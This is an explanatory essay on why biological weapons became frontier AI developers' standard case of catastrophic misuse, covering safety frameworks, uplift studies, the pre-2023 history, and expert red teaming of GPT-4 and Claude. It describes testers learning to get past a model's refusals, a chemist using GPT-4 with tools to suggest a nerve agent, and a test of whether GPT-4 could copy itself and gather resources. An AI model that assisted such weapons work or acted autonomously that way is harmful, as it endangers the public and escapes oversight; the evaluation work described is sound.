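# How biological weapons became the standard case of catastrophic AI misuse

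## What it means for biological weapons to be the standard case of catastrophic AI misuse

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for ways someone could use them to do great harm. From 2023 onward, their foremost concern became that a model might help someone make a biological weapon, meaning a disease-causing organism or a toxin for deliberate release on people, animals or crops. Biological weapons are the standard case of catastrophic misuse in the sense that developers came to name this danger first, test for it first, and design their rules and safeguards around it. This priority needs explaining because people mostly use these models to write, program and look things up.

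### The vocabulary

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of such a model to cause mass casualties or comparable damage. This definition excludes laboratory accidents and harm that AI systems cause without anyone intending it.

There is no agreed threshold for how much harm counts as a catastrophe. California's Senate Bill 53, a law on frontier models, sets it at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. (The text appears in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities.) Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for much larger harms, such as existential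 threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. The higher the threshold, the fewer weapons other than biological ones can meet it. A severe pandemic could meet both definitions, while a poison gas attack on a crowded station could meet California's but hardly Anthropic's.

Officials and developers often treat chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one category, CBRN. A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

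Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with an AI model than with the internet and other ordinary resources. A model that only repeats what a library already holds gives little or no uplift. The measure depends on the baseline, and developers choose different ones. In the policy excerpts that METR collected, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, while Amazon compares its own with other publicly available research and tools. Unlike OpenAI's baseline, Amazon's can rise as better tools become public.

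*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, describes the main ways to test an AI model for harmful abilities. Some tests are automatic, such as multiple-choice questions. In red teaming, people or other AI models try to get the model to show harmful abilities. In expert red teaming, the people are specialists, in this case biologists and weapons experts. An uplift study is a randomised trial in which some participants attempt a task with the model and others without it, and the researchers compare the results.

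A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Most include capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. These safeguards include refusals, filters on what users ask and what the model answers, account monitoring, and protection against theft of the model.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* shows how these parts connect. Meta starts from an outcome it wants to prevent, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill. It works out which scenarios could lead to that outcome and which abilities a model would need to contribute. Staff then typically test a version of the model without its safety measures. If releasing the model could contribute substantially to any of the scenarios, Meta rates it "high" risk and will release it only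 after adding safeguards and checking that they reduce the risk. Meta can release a model rated "moderate or lower" without specific measures against those scenarios.

### Four things "priority" can mean

When people call biology a priority for AI developers, they may mean that developers name the risk in public, test for it, have written a threshold for it, or have put safeguards in place because of it. These are separate steps, and some are more burdensome than others. Naming a risk takes little effort, but filters can block the questions of legitimate scientists, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, points out in a brief on biological misuse.

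Cohere (2025), which sells language models to businesses, mentions biological risk in its framework but sets no threshold for it. It brings up the risk mainly to criticize the research, arguing that studies ignore every step towards a weapon beyond access to information and do not systematically compare language models with the internet. The second criticism was too strong, because a 2023 experiment, described in a footnote to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), made that comparison. Cohere concentrates on harms it can measure or observe today, such as insecure code and discriminatory outputs.

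A developer can also test for a dangerous ability without setting a threshold for it. In the May 2025 version of its policy, which METR excerpts, Anthropic promised to test whether its models could enhance or automate sophisticated cyberattacks. It set no threshold because it did not yet know where one should lie or whether the same abilities might help defenders as much as attackers.

A company can set a threshold long before any model comes near it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April, included a "Critical" level for cyberattack, roughly defined as a model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. For almost sixteen months, OpenAI rated its models below that level. It then announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the level for Astra, a model it had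 not yet released. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules.

A company can add safeguards even when no threshold requires them. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against general release of Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and used it for defensive cybersecurity instead. Anthropic explained that the decision did not stem from the requirements of its safety framework. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think* quoted this explanation and suggested that either the framework had failed to stop a dangerous release, or the danger was of a specific kind that called for a limited release on other grounds.

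Biology had all four kinds of priority at Anthropic by 2025. When the company released Claude Opus 4 that year, it activated a stricter tier of protections, "AI Safety Level 3", against help with CBRN weapons, and aimed them first at biological ones. Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that the model would give meaningful help to a person with basic scientific training, though it had not established that the model could turn such a person into a weapon-maker. OpenAI applied much the same standard to Astra a year later, so activated safeguards are weaker evidence of danger than they may look.

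### Chemical and nuclear weapons, design tools and accidents

The label CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) makes the concern look broader than it is. Of the twelve frameworks in METR's December 2025 comparison, six use the full CBRN category: those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Another five, from OpenAI, Meta, Naver, Magic and G42, name biological weapons alone or together with chemical ones. None names chemical or nuclear weapons without also naming biological ones. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological weapons only as a topic for further research. Anthropic has since narrowed its list. The first two thresholds in its July 2026 policy concern chemical and biological weapons, and the policy has no threshold for nuclear or radiological ones.

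Biological weapons stand out even from the chemical weapons they are grouped with. The second of those Anthropic thresholds concerns new weapons that could do damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, and it is much easier to imagine a contagious disease doing that than a chemical. Pannu and colleagues also treat contagious pathogens as the greater danger, because toxins and pathogens that do not spread from person to person can harm large groups but the harm is self-limiting. They therefore want tests to start with AI abilities that could lead to a pandemic.

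Biological design tools are a different kind of AI from chatbots. They learn from biological data, such as genetic sequences or protein structures, and predict or design molecules. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is their best-known relative. People usually worry that a chatbot will coach a beginner through work that used to need training, but with design tools they worry more that a skilled person could make something more dangerous than anything found in nature. Developers' frameworks deal mostly with chatbots. Pannu and colleagues found that the few published biosecurity studies mainly assessed language models, and they knew of no published outside assessment of models trained on biological sequences or structures. Researchers are also combining the two kinds of system by building chat interfaces that operate design tools for the user.

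Accidents are also distinct from misuse. If a well-meaning laboratory used a model to speed up its research and a virus escaped, the result might be just as deadly as an attack, but no one would have intended it. Biosecurity, in the broad sense, is the work of preventing both deliberate and accidental releases of dangerous organisms, and biologists have long worried about both. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI likewise covers CBRN "attacks or accidents", in the passage that METR reproduces. The developers' thresholds, however, mostly depend on what a malicious person could achieve.

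### Does every framework mention biology?

In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that every frontier developer's safety framework mentioned biological risk, citing the frameworks METR had collected by that July. It called this "striking—but not necessarily intuitive", because language models are generalists and developers could have focused on many other security threats.

METR's later comparison supports the remark only in its literal wording, which requires no more than a mention of biology. Eleven of the twelve frameworks list biological weapons among the threats they cover. Cohere's does not, but it still contains "some reference" to biology because the company discusses its doubts about the research.

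Cyber misuse appears about as often. In the same table, eleven of the twelve frameworks list some form of it, and the exception is Naver's, for which METR gives biochemical weapons as the example of misuse. Biology's lead is clearer in the capability thresholds, though still smaller than Anthropic's remark might suggest. Nine of the frameworks contain such thresholds, and all nine have one that covers biological weapons. Going by the excerpts METR prints, seven have one for cyberattack. Of the other two, Anthropic had left open whether to set one, and xAI was relying on its ordinary refusal policy.

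According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the biological thresholds are also typically slight variations on one test: whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other resources. Companies with different products and customers are unlikely to have chosen the same test independently. They may have copied one another or listened to the same advisers.

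A claim about "every published framework" also leaves out developers that have not published one. METR's undated index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six organisations that had signed an international pledge to publish a framework but had not yet done so, including Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China. The lack of a framework is not evidence of how they rank biological risks.

AI companies have come to treat cyberattack more like biology since METR made its comparison. OpenAI made its announcement about Astra, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with added safeguards that block high-risk tasks in both fields. Yet the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy still opens with chemical and biological weapons and has no separate threshold for cyberattack.

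### What put biology first?

There are four candidate answers: evidence, argument, particular people and convenience. They leave different traces.

It is unclear whether test results led developers to treat biological weapons as the standard case. If they did, tests should have shown a danger before developers wrote rules about it. Companies began publishing frameworks in September 2023, but the 2023 experiment in Anthropic's footnote found no statistically significant difference between attack plans made with a language model and plans made with the internet alone. Other tests from that year may have found a difference.

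Pandemics can kill on a scale that few other attacks approach, so even a small chance that AI makes one more likely might justify ranking biological weapons first among AI misuse risks. This argument could have made them the standard case without any testing, and it was available before there were capable chatbots to test.

If particular people were influential, they would be among those who ran the tests, advised the companies and briefed officials. Their influence would also help explain why the thresholds are so alike.

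Companies can favour risks that are convenient to test, and this is harder to notice because it can look like sound method. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives five criteria for the risks the company tracks: plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Four of these describe the danger, but whether a risk is measurable depends on the state of the tests. That criterion favours fields in which examiners can write questions with right and wrong answers and have specialists mark them. Meta similarly counts a risk as plausible only if the company can define a scenario to simulate. A danger that is just as grave but harder to test, such as the slow manipulation of public opinion, would start at a disadvantage.

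More than one of these answers could be right, and biology may have still ranked first in 2025 for a different reason than in 2023. Did the tests, the arguments, the advisers or the rules come earliest?

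## What AI developers and biosecurity researchers feared before 2023

Philosophers and biologists who study threats to humanity were arguing for ranking biological weapons first years before the tests, the briefings or the rules. The argument did not come from AI developers. People who thought about the misuse of AI in those years mostly worried about hacking, drones, propaganda and fraud. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, co-wrote a hundred-page report on malicious AI in 2018 that barely mentions biological weapons. In July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) treated them as the "biggest private fear" of AI's leaders.

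### Phishing, drones and surveillance

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) grew out of a workshop on "bad actor risks" in Oxford in February 2017, which brought together specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. The report sorted the threats into three domains. Digital security covers hacking and tricks such as spear phishing, in which an attacker tailors a message to its victim. Physical security covers attacks with drones and other robots. Political security covers surveillance, propaganda and faked video.

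The paper illustrated the domains with short stories. In one, a cleaning robot with a hidden bomb slips in among the robots at a ministry and kills the finance minister. In another, a prediction program flags a man as a threat after he rants online and orders smoke bombs for a protest, and police arrest him.

None of the stories involves a disease. Biological weapons come up in an appendix, where Brundage and colleagues list other technologies with both peaceful and military uses, among them cryptography and nuclear technology, and suggest that AI researchers learn from how governments controlled them. Elsewhere they praise the 1975 Asilomar conference, which dealt with the risks of early genetic engineering. They also recommend that decisions about which AI results to publish follow the model of biologists' debate about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make organisms more dangerous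 to study a threat.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* already contains much of the reasoning that later put biology first, but applies it to other weapons. It lists the threat that AI could give unskilled people abilities that used to take skill, with the example of a long-range rifle that aims itself. It also says that some of the most worrying attacks might come from small groups and individuals with "preferences far outside what is typical". With a pathogen in place of the rifle, this reasoning is close to the test that most developers later wrote into their safety frameworks.

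The authors knew about biological risks. The workshop's participants included Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who would soon publish an estimate of the danger from engineered pandemics, and Guy Collyer of the Organization for Global Biorisk Reduction. In the acknowledgements, the authors thanked Nick Bostrom, whose Oxford institute co-organised the event.

More likely, Brundage and colleagues left out biology because they considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. The AI of 2018 could recognise faces, play Go and imitate voices, but it could not usefully answer questions about virology. The five-year period ended in February 2023, a few weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, which specialists had already questioned about weapons.

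### GPT-2 and fake news

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abusive posts on social media. It released the rest in stages, finishing in November. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the delay as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. AI researchers argued over the decision, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that some still recommended staged release four years later.

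During those nine months, OpenAI sorted potential attackers by skill and resources, and monitored forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. Its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), describes some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly by people who understood little about machine learning, and no sign that anyone was acting on it. The report adds that well-resourced groups, such as government-sponsored ones, are much harder to observe.

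Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, outside researchers at Cornell University, also tested GPT-2 by having it continue a real *New York Times* article and showing readers the most readable results. Readers found the stories from the second-smallest version credible about 66 percent of the time. The figure was around 75 percent for the two largest versions, close to that for real articles.

OpenAI brought in terrorism specialists from the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. They trained copies of GPT-2 further on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writings, and checked whether the output kept to each ideology. It mostly did, and the extra training made the text much harder for a leading detector of machine-written text to spot. The specialists concluded that extremists could use such models to win recruits and flood online conversations. OpenAI's report does not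 include biological weapons in its account of misuse. It lists biological uses among the benefits, such as tools for analysing biomedical literature and answering medical questions.

This emphasis suited what GPT-2 could do. In a follow-up study at Cornell, readers often noticed mistakes in the generated stories but explained them away because the stories still seemed plausible. Propaganda can work despite such mistakes, so a model that wrote fluently but got its facts wrong was much more useful to a propagandist than to someone who needed accurate laboratory instructions.

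OpenAI's concerns had changed little by 2020, when it introduced the much larger GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) listed misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, and fraudulent academic essays as examples of misuse.

Before releasing more of GPT-2, OpenAI lent an unreleased model to outside specialists, asked them how a malicious person might use it, and took their answers into account. Expert red teaming for weapons knowledge later followed much the same procedure with different specialists.

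### Twenty-one risks

By 2021 language models had improved enough for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to attempt a full list of the harms they might do. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) identified 21 risks in six areas. Most of these risks do not require a malicious user. They include discrimination, false medical advice, leaks of private data, overreliance on chatbots, environmental costs and the loss of creative jobs.

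One of the six areas, malicious use, contains four risks: cheaper and more effective disinformation; fraud and targeted manipulation; help with writing code for cyberattacks or weapons; and illegitimate surveillance and censorship. Biological weapons are not among the 21 risks. The "viruses" mentioned in the summary are computer viruses.

Another term in the list, "information hazards," could mislead readers from biosecurity. DeepMind's researchers used it for models that leak or correctly infer private and other sensitive information. Biosecurity researchers use the term, which Bostrom had coined a decade earlier, for true information that could help someone do harm, such as a finding about what makes a virus more dangerous.

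Weidinger and colleagues deliberately left out risks that they expected to depend on capabilities several years away, so their taxonomy is weak evidence of how seriously they took biological weapons. But it suggests that in the summer of 2021, when they finished the work, a group of more than twenty researchers did not regard help with such weapons as a near-term risk of language models. Little more than a year later, OpenAI had specialists checking whether GPT-4 could provide such help.

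### Engineered pandemics as a threat to humanity

Researchers concerned with humanity's survival first asked which events could kill a large part of the world's population, and only then which technologies might cause them. They ranked engineered pandemics near the top, for reasons that had little to do with AI.

Bostrom gave the most general version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity cannot put a ball back, and Bostrom thought it had avoided a black one mainly by luck. Nuclear weapons happen to require materials that are very hard to make. If they had been easy to build, any angry individual could have destroyed a city.

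The danger in such a case comes from having an easy-to-use weapon in what Bostrom called the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone opposes, the world cannot reliably solve problems that need global cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would choose mass destruction even if it greatly harmed them too. If enough people can use the weapon, they will include at least one of those few. Bostrom hypothesised that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves this condition. He defined devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a similarly severe economic collapse.

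Bostrom's first example was a set of do-it-yourself tools that would let anybody with basic training in biology kill millions. He describes what would follow if such a weapon became easy to make, but leaves open whether biology will ever supply one. His argument depends mainly on how many people are capable of making the weapon, which is why people applied it so readily to AI. A chatbot that could coach beginners through laboratory work could increase that number even if it discovered nothing new.

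In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or some other permanent destruction of humanity's potential.

| Source of the catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next century |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with humanity's | about 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | about 1 in 30 |
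| Nuclear war | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | about 1 in 10,000 |

Ord ranked engineered pandemics second among the dangers he named, and considered them more than thirty times as likely as nuclear war to end humanity's prospects. He also thought the world was neglecting them. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant.

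Ord's estimate for AI covers the risk from systems that act against human wishes, not the risk of people misusing them. But for readers who took his estimates seriously, a scenario in which AI made it easier to engineer a pandemic combined the two largest risks he had named.

Ord presented his estimates as his own judgement and warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. Others disagreed by far more. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reported on a 2022 tournament for subject specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on shorter-term questions. The median specialist put the chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 1 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at about 0.01 percent, lower than the superforecasters' figure for nuclear war. These figures are only loosely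 comparable with Ord's, because his definition of catastrophe is broader and his period longer, but they show that the high ranking of engineered pandemics depended a good deal on who was asked.

### Esvelt, COVID-19 and the question of know-how

In November 2022, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, predicted in his paper *Delay, Detect, Defend* that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to start new pandemics single-handedly. Some scientists search for viruses that could cause a pandemic and publish what they find so that others can prepare. Esvelt argued that a credible discovery of this kind would also give a weapon to everyone with enough laboratory training to use it. He wanted governments to discourage the search, require checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and invest in early detection and protective equipment.

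Esvelt treated a lack of information as the main obstacle to a skilled person starting a pandemic. His warning did not depend on AI, but language models provide information. People had long worried about easy access to dangerous knowledge. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) begins in the spring of 1995, when the Oklahoma City bombing drew lawmakers' attention to instructions for homemade explosives on the early internet and Senator Dianne Feinstein pushed for a law against publishing them.

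Other scholars doubted that information was the main obstacle. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that even the Soviet and American programmes had struggled because so much of the work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire in the laboratory and find hard to put into words. The experience of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo seems to support her argument. It had money and laboratories, but its biological attacks failed and it turned to nerve gas. However, the failure of one incompetent cult is weak evidence about what a more careful group could do, and Esvelt was writing about people who already had the training. The disagreement matters for language models because a chatbot that can supply information is dangerous if information is what people lack, but if they lack skill, it would also have to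 teach laboratory work well.

COVID-19 made these fears easier for people outside the field to imagine, because they had seen a disease shut down much of the world economy. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, although the virus killed only a small fraction of those it infected. Esvelt took this as proof that the world was vulnerable to a single mild virus, and asked what several worse ones, released on purpose, would do.

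The effect on public funding was weaker than on attention. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending about $65 billion on pandemic preparedness over seven to ten years, but Congress never provided most of it. Much of the plan concerned vaccines, treatments and monitoring, which would help against any outbreak, deliberate or not. Private donors also gave more to biosecurity, and some of them were funding AI policy work too.

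### From toxic molecules to pandemics

Until 2022, hardly any experiment connected AI with weapons of mass destruction. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that used machine learning to look for new drugs, ran the experiment that made the connection famous. The organisers of a Swiss conference on new technology and weapons had asked the company how someone might misuse its software. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment that followed.

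The company's model proposed molecules and scored them, normally giving lower scores to those likely to be toxic. For the experiment, the researchers made it favour toxicity instead. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 molecules that met their target. The researchers made none of them, so these were computer predictions rather than working weapons.

This result differed from what later became the standard case of misuse in two ways. First, it was chemical rather than biological, because drug-discovery models of this kind deal with small molecules and their effects on the body. A model that predicts toxicity cannot predict how well a virus would spread from person to person. Second, the model was a specialised tool used by the experts who had built it, whereas the later case involved a chatbot that a beginner could use for guidance. The experiment showed that a useful model could be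 made harmful with very little effort, but it did not test how much a model could help unskilled people.

Urbina and colleagues wrote that debate about AI's effects on society had focused on safety, privacy, discrimination and crime, and had neglected national and international security. The OpenAI and DeepMind reports support this claim. Even Brundage and colleagues, who wrote about security, had not considered a program that designs poisons.

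Other writers soon used the experiment to support broader claims. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) described it in the bioterrorism section of *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. In the same few paragraphs, they warned that general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT could gather expert knowledge about deadly pathogens for people who lacked it, and that methods like those used to find the toxic molecules might one day be used to design worse pathogens. Both claims may be true, but the experiment is not direct evidence for either.

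The work by Urbina and colleagues spread widely because it offered a result that could be stated in one sentence, that a model had generated 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in six hours. Bostrom and Ord had offered arguments, and Esvelt a forecast. No comparable result existed for pathogens or chatbots, so people who feared either cited this one as the closest available.

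## Expert testing of GPT-4 and Claude for weapons knowledge

When OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, there was hardly any public evidence on whether a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon. To find out, OpenAI recruited outside specialists to probe GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Anthropic approached Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, which began testing language models in February 2023.

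Both projects used expert red teaming. In earlier tests, Anthropic had relied on crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to provoke its models into bad answers. Crowdworkers can recognise an insult, but they usually cannot tell whether an answer about virology is correct, let alone useful to an attacker. Specialists can judge both, and they also know which facts are hard to find elsewhere.

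Expert testing depends on a guess about where the danger lies. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report released with the model, explains that the company started with a hypothesis about which areas carried the highest risk, tested those and adjusted as it went. A company that recruits no biologists is unlikely to learn what information about viruses its model can provide. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore had some reason to suspect biology before they had any results.

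### How OpenAI chose its testers

OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts, mainly from thirteen fields: biological risk, chemistry, nuclear risks, cybersecurity, disinformation, fairness, alignment research (which tries to make AI systems do what people intend), trust and safety, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education and healthcare.

The testers' work was varied. Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of them for *OpenAI's red team*, in the *Financial Times*. Roya Pakzad, who studies technology and human rights, wrote prompts in English and Farsi to look for religious and gender bias, and found that GPT-4 made up more names and events in Farsi. Anna Mills, a writing teacher, looked at whether students would learn less. Paul Röttger, a specialist in online hate, told Smith (2023), in *'The risk surface is massive'*, that he had tried to get the model to write terrorist recruitment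 messages and encourage self-harm.

OpenAI said it chose the fields mainly because of risks already observed in AI systems and growing interest from users. For the observed risks, the system card cites DeepMind's 2021 list of 21 risks and a paper on models that write code. DeepMind's list does not include biological weapons, so it is unlikely to have led OpenAI to biologists. OpenAI said other factors also played a part but did not name them.

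Most of OpenAI's testers for GPT-4 had higher education or industry experience, and they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only African among them. OpenAI thought its way of finding researchers probably favoured risks that were already "top of mind" among academics and at AI firms.

This admission is some evidence that particular people helped to put biology on the list. The testers included Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, who wrote about AI and bioterrorism in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* a few months after GPT-4 came out. Jason Matheny, who commented on drafts of the system card, was the head of RAND, a research institute that soon ran its own experiment on AI and biological attacks. But the people OpenAI consulted also included economists, teachers and specialists in online hate, and the same bias would have favoured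 their concerns. The bias can help to explain why OpenAI tested for biological weapons, but not why they later outranked the other dangers it tested for.

### One risk among twelve

The system card lists twelve risks that OpenAI explored, from "hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact) to overreliance by users. "Proliferation of conventional and unconventional weapons" is fifth, between disinformation and privacy. Biological weapons share this entry with chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI noted in a footnote that the order is not a ranking, though it conceded that any such list will favour some perspectives.

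OpenAI gave weapons of mass destruction less prominence than other risks, discussing them only in the body of the GPT-4 system card. The card's overview highlights the model's potential to identify private individuals, make parts of a cyberattack cheaper and give guidance on illegal activities. It also reports a test of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help.

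Specialists tested GPT-4's weapons knowledge by putting the same questions to it and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. OpenAI concluded that the main danger was the model's ability to find public but hard-to-locate information and explain it in a way a non-expert could understand. That ability would be most useful to people without formal scientific training. The testers also thought the model's feedback on plans to acquire a weapon might help an attacker.

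GPT-4 also had serious weaknesses. Its answers were often too vague to use, impractical, or wrong in ways that could delay an attacker. Longer answers contained more mistakes, which matters because making a weapon takes many steps. The testers could not get it to engineer new biochemical substances. OpenAI judged that access to GPT-4 was not enough to produce a weapon, because an attacker would also need materials and equipment that are hard to obtain.

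A few hours is a small saving in a project that would probably take months or years. The system card does not report how many specialists took part, how many questions they compared or how long the searches took. *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI* (Gaulkin, 2023), an interview with Lauren Kahn, one of the testers, reports that there was no rigorous comparison of speed between GPT-4 and other methods. OpenAI was much more exact about offensive language, reporting that GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73 percent of the time on a standard set of prompts, compared with 6.48 percent for its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

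The comparison with search engines was nevertheless an advance on earlier discussions of the risk, because it was an attempt to measure uplift.

### A chemist's alarm and a security researcher's doubts

Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, began using early versions of GPT-4 in September 2022, according to the university. He told Murgia that he had used the model to suggest a new nerve agent. He had connected it to outside sources, including scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and the system had found somewhere to make the compound. White expected GPT-4 to make chemists faster and more accurate, but saw a significant risk that people would use it for dangerous chemistry.

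White's experiment resembled the toxic-molecule experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, except that it used a general-purpose chatbot that could operate several tools in turn. In the system card's harmless example of this ability, a tester starts from a leukaemia drug and has GPT-4 look for similar compounds that are on sale. Neither experiment involved a beginner or a pathogen.

Kahn, then a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, was much calmer. She studies how AI might lead countries into unintended conflict. She spent about ten hours testing GPT-4, mostly on disinformation, hacking and ways to disrupt military systems by corrupting their data. She told Gaulkin that she "didn't think it was that scary". She thought most of the risk came from malicious people who would exist with or without GPT-4, and that GPT-4 by itself would not dramatically help them get around export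 controls or obtain privileged knowledge.

Her remarks to Murgia two weeks later sound more worried. When she first asked GPT-4 about cyberattacks on military systems, she had not expected such detailed instructions. She and other security testers also found that GPT-4's answers became considerably safer during the project. These statements are compatible, because GPT-4 could give her more detail than she expected and still add little to what attackers could already do.

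White and Kahn were also addressing different questions. White had shown what an expert could do with GPT-4 and a set of tools, while Kahn was judging how much more dangerous the model was than Google. Neither was a specialist in biological weapons. Their accounts made the worry about GPT-4 and weapons more concrete, but they are poor evidence for ranking biology above chemistry or hacking.

The project may also have missed some of what GPT-4 could do. Nathan Labenz, who runs a video software company and joined as a tester, recalls in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that only about 30 people took part, that half of them were barely engaged and that OpenAI gave them little guidance. He thought many of them underestimated the model because their prompts kept it from reasoning step by step.

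Labenz had a grievance against OpenAI, which removed him from the project after he discussed it with a member of its board. His figure of 30 probably reflects an earlier stage than the card's figure of more than 50. He later credited OpenAI with a good balance between releasing products and investing in safety. He was still right that a tester who fails to get dangerous help from a model may simply not have known how to ask. Aviv Ovadya, another member of the team, also argued in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says* that such testing needed to go further.

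### Gryphon's questions for Claude

Anthropic's project was narrower and more systematic. It began when Anthropic asked the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to red-team its models, according to *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, prepared for a Senate forum in December 2023. Gryphon used staff with advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and long experience in biosecurity.

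Anthropic's post *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (July 2023) explains that the company and the experts first worked out what would count as dangerous: which information could contribute to harm, how someone would have to combine it, and how accurate and frequent the answers would need to be. An attacker usually needs many correct pieces of information that fit together, so one alarming paragraph is not enough.

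Gryphon then wrote a rubric of several dozen questions covering the whole process of developing a biological weapon, with a focus on points where a lack of knowledge was likely to stop someone. The experts used a secure version of the model without the monitoring and filters used on the public one, and learned how to get past its refusals. They spent more than 150 hours on the work over six months.

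They asked every question at least ten times, because a language model can give a different answer each time. If a model answers a question correctly one time in five, a single attempt would miss this ability 80 percent of the time, but ten attempts would all miss it only 11 percent of the time. Repetition also shows how reliably the model answers correctly, so that one lucky answer isn't mistaken for consistent ability.

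The models often made mistakes or invented answers. Yet they answered almost all of the questions accurately at least some of the time, and some critical ones almost every time. Casagrande reported that the models could help experienced scientists with subjects they hadn't trained in, and could help less experienced people solve problems in the laboratory. The results left him "surprised and dismayed". Anthropic reported more cautiously that the models sometimes produced detailed, expert-level knowledge. This was rare in most of the areas studied but frequent in others.

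Answers that are right "at least sometimes" are much less useful to a beginner than to an examiner, because the beginner can't tell which ones are correct. Errors also accumulate. If a project needs ten correct answers and a model gets each one right 80 percent of the time, it will get all ten right only about 11 percent of the time. At 95 percent accuracy, the figure rises to about 60 percent. This calculation is only an illustration, since it assumes that the errors are independent and that the user catches none of them. But it shows why a model could answer many biology questions correctly and still be a poor guide to a long project, and why a modest improvement in accuracy might quickly change that.

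Casagrande said the test had not shown that the knowledge would be enough to enable an attack, or that a chatbot was a better source than a search engine or a library. Anthropic nevertheless wrote in a post that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker compared with the internet alone, and could make some otherwise impossible tasks possible. It thought both effects were "likely small today". The post listed a comparison with search engines as an important future experiment, so Anthropic's assessment was the judgement of people who had studied the answers closely, not a measurement of uplift.

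### How a weak result became a forecast

Gryphon based its forecast on a comparison of current models with older ones. Working with the developers, it also tested versions that simulated the performance of models from several months or a year earlier. It asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times. The older versions did significantly worse. If Gryphon had tested only the current models, it might have concluded that they knew a surprising amount but were too unreliable to be very dangerous.

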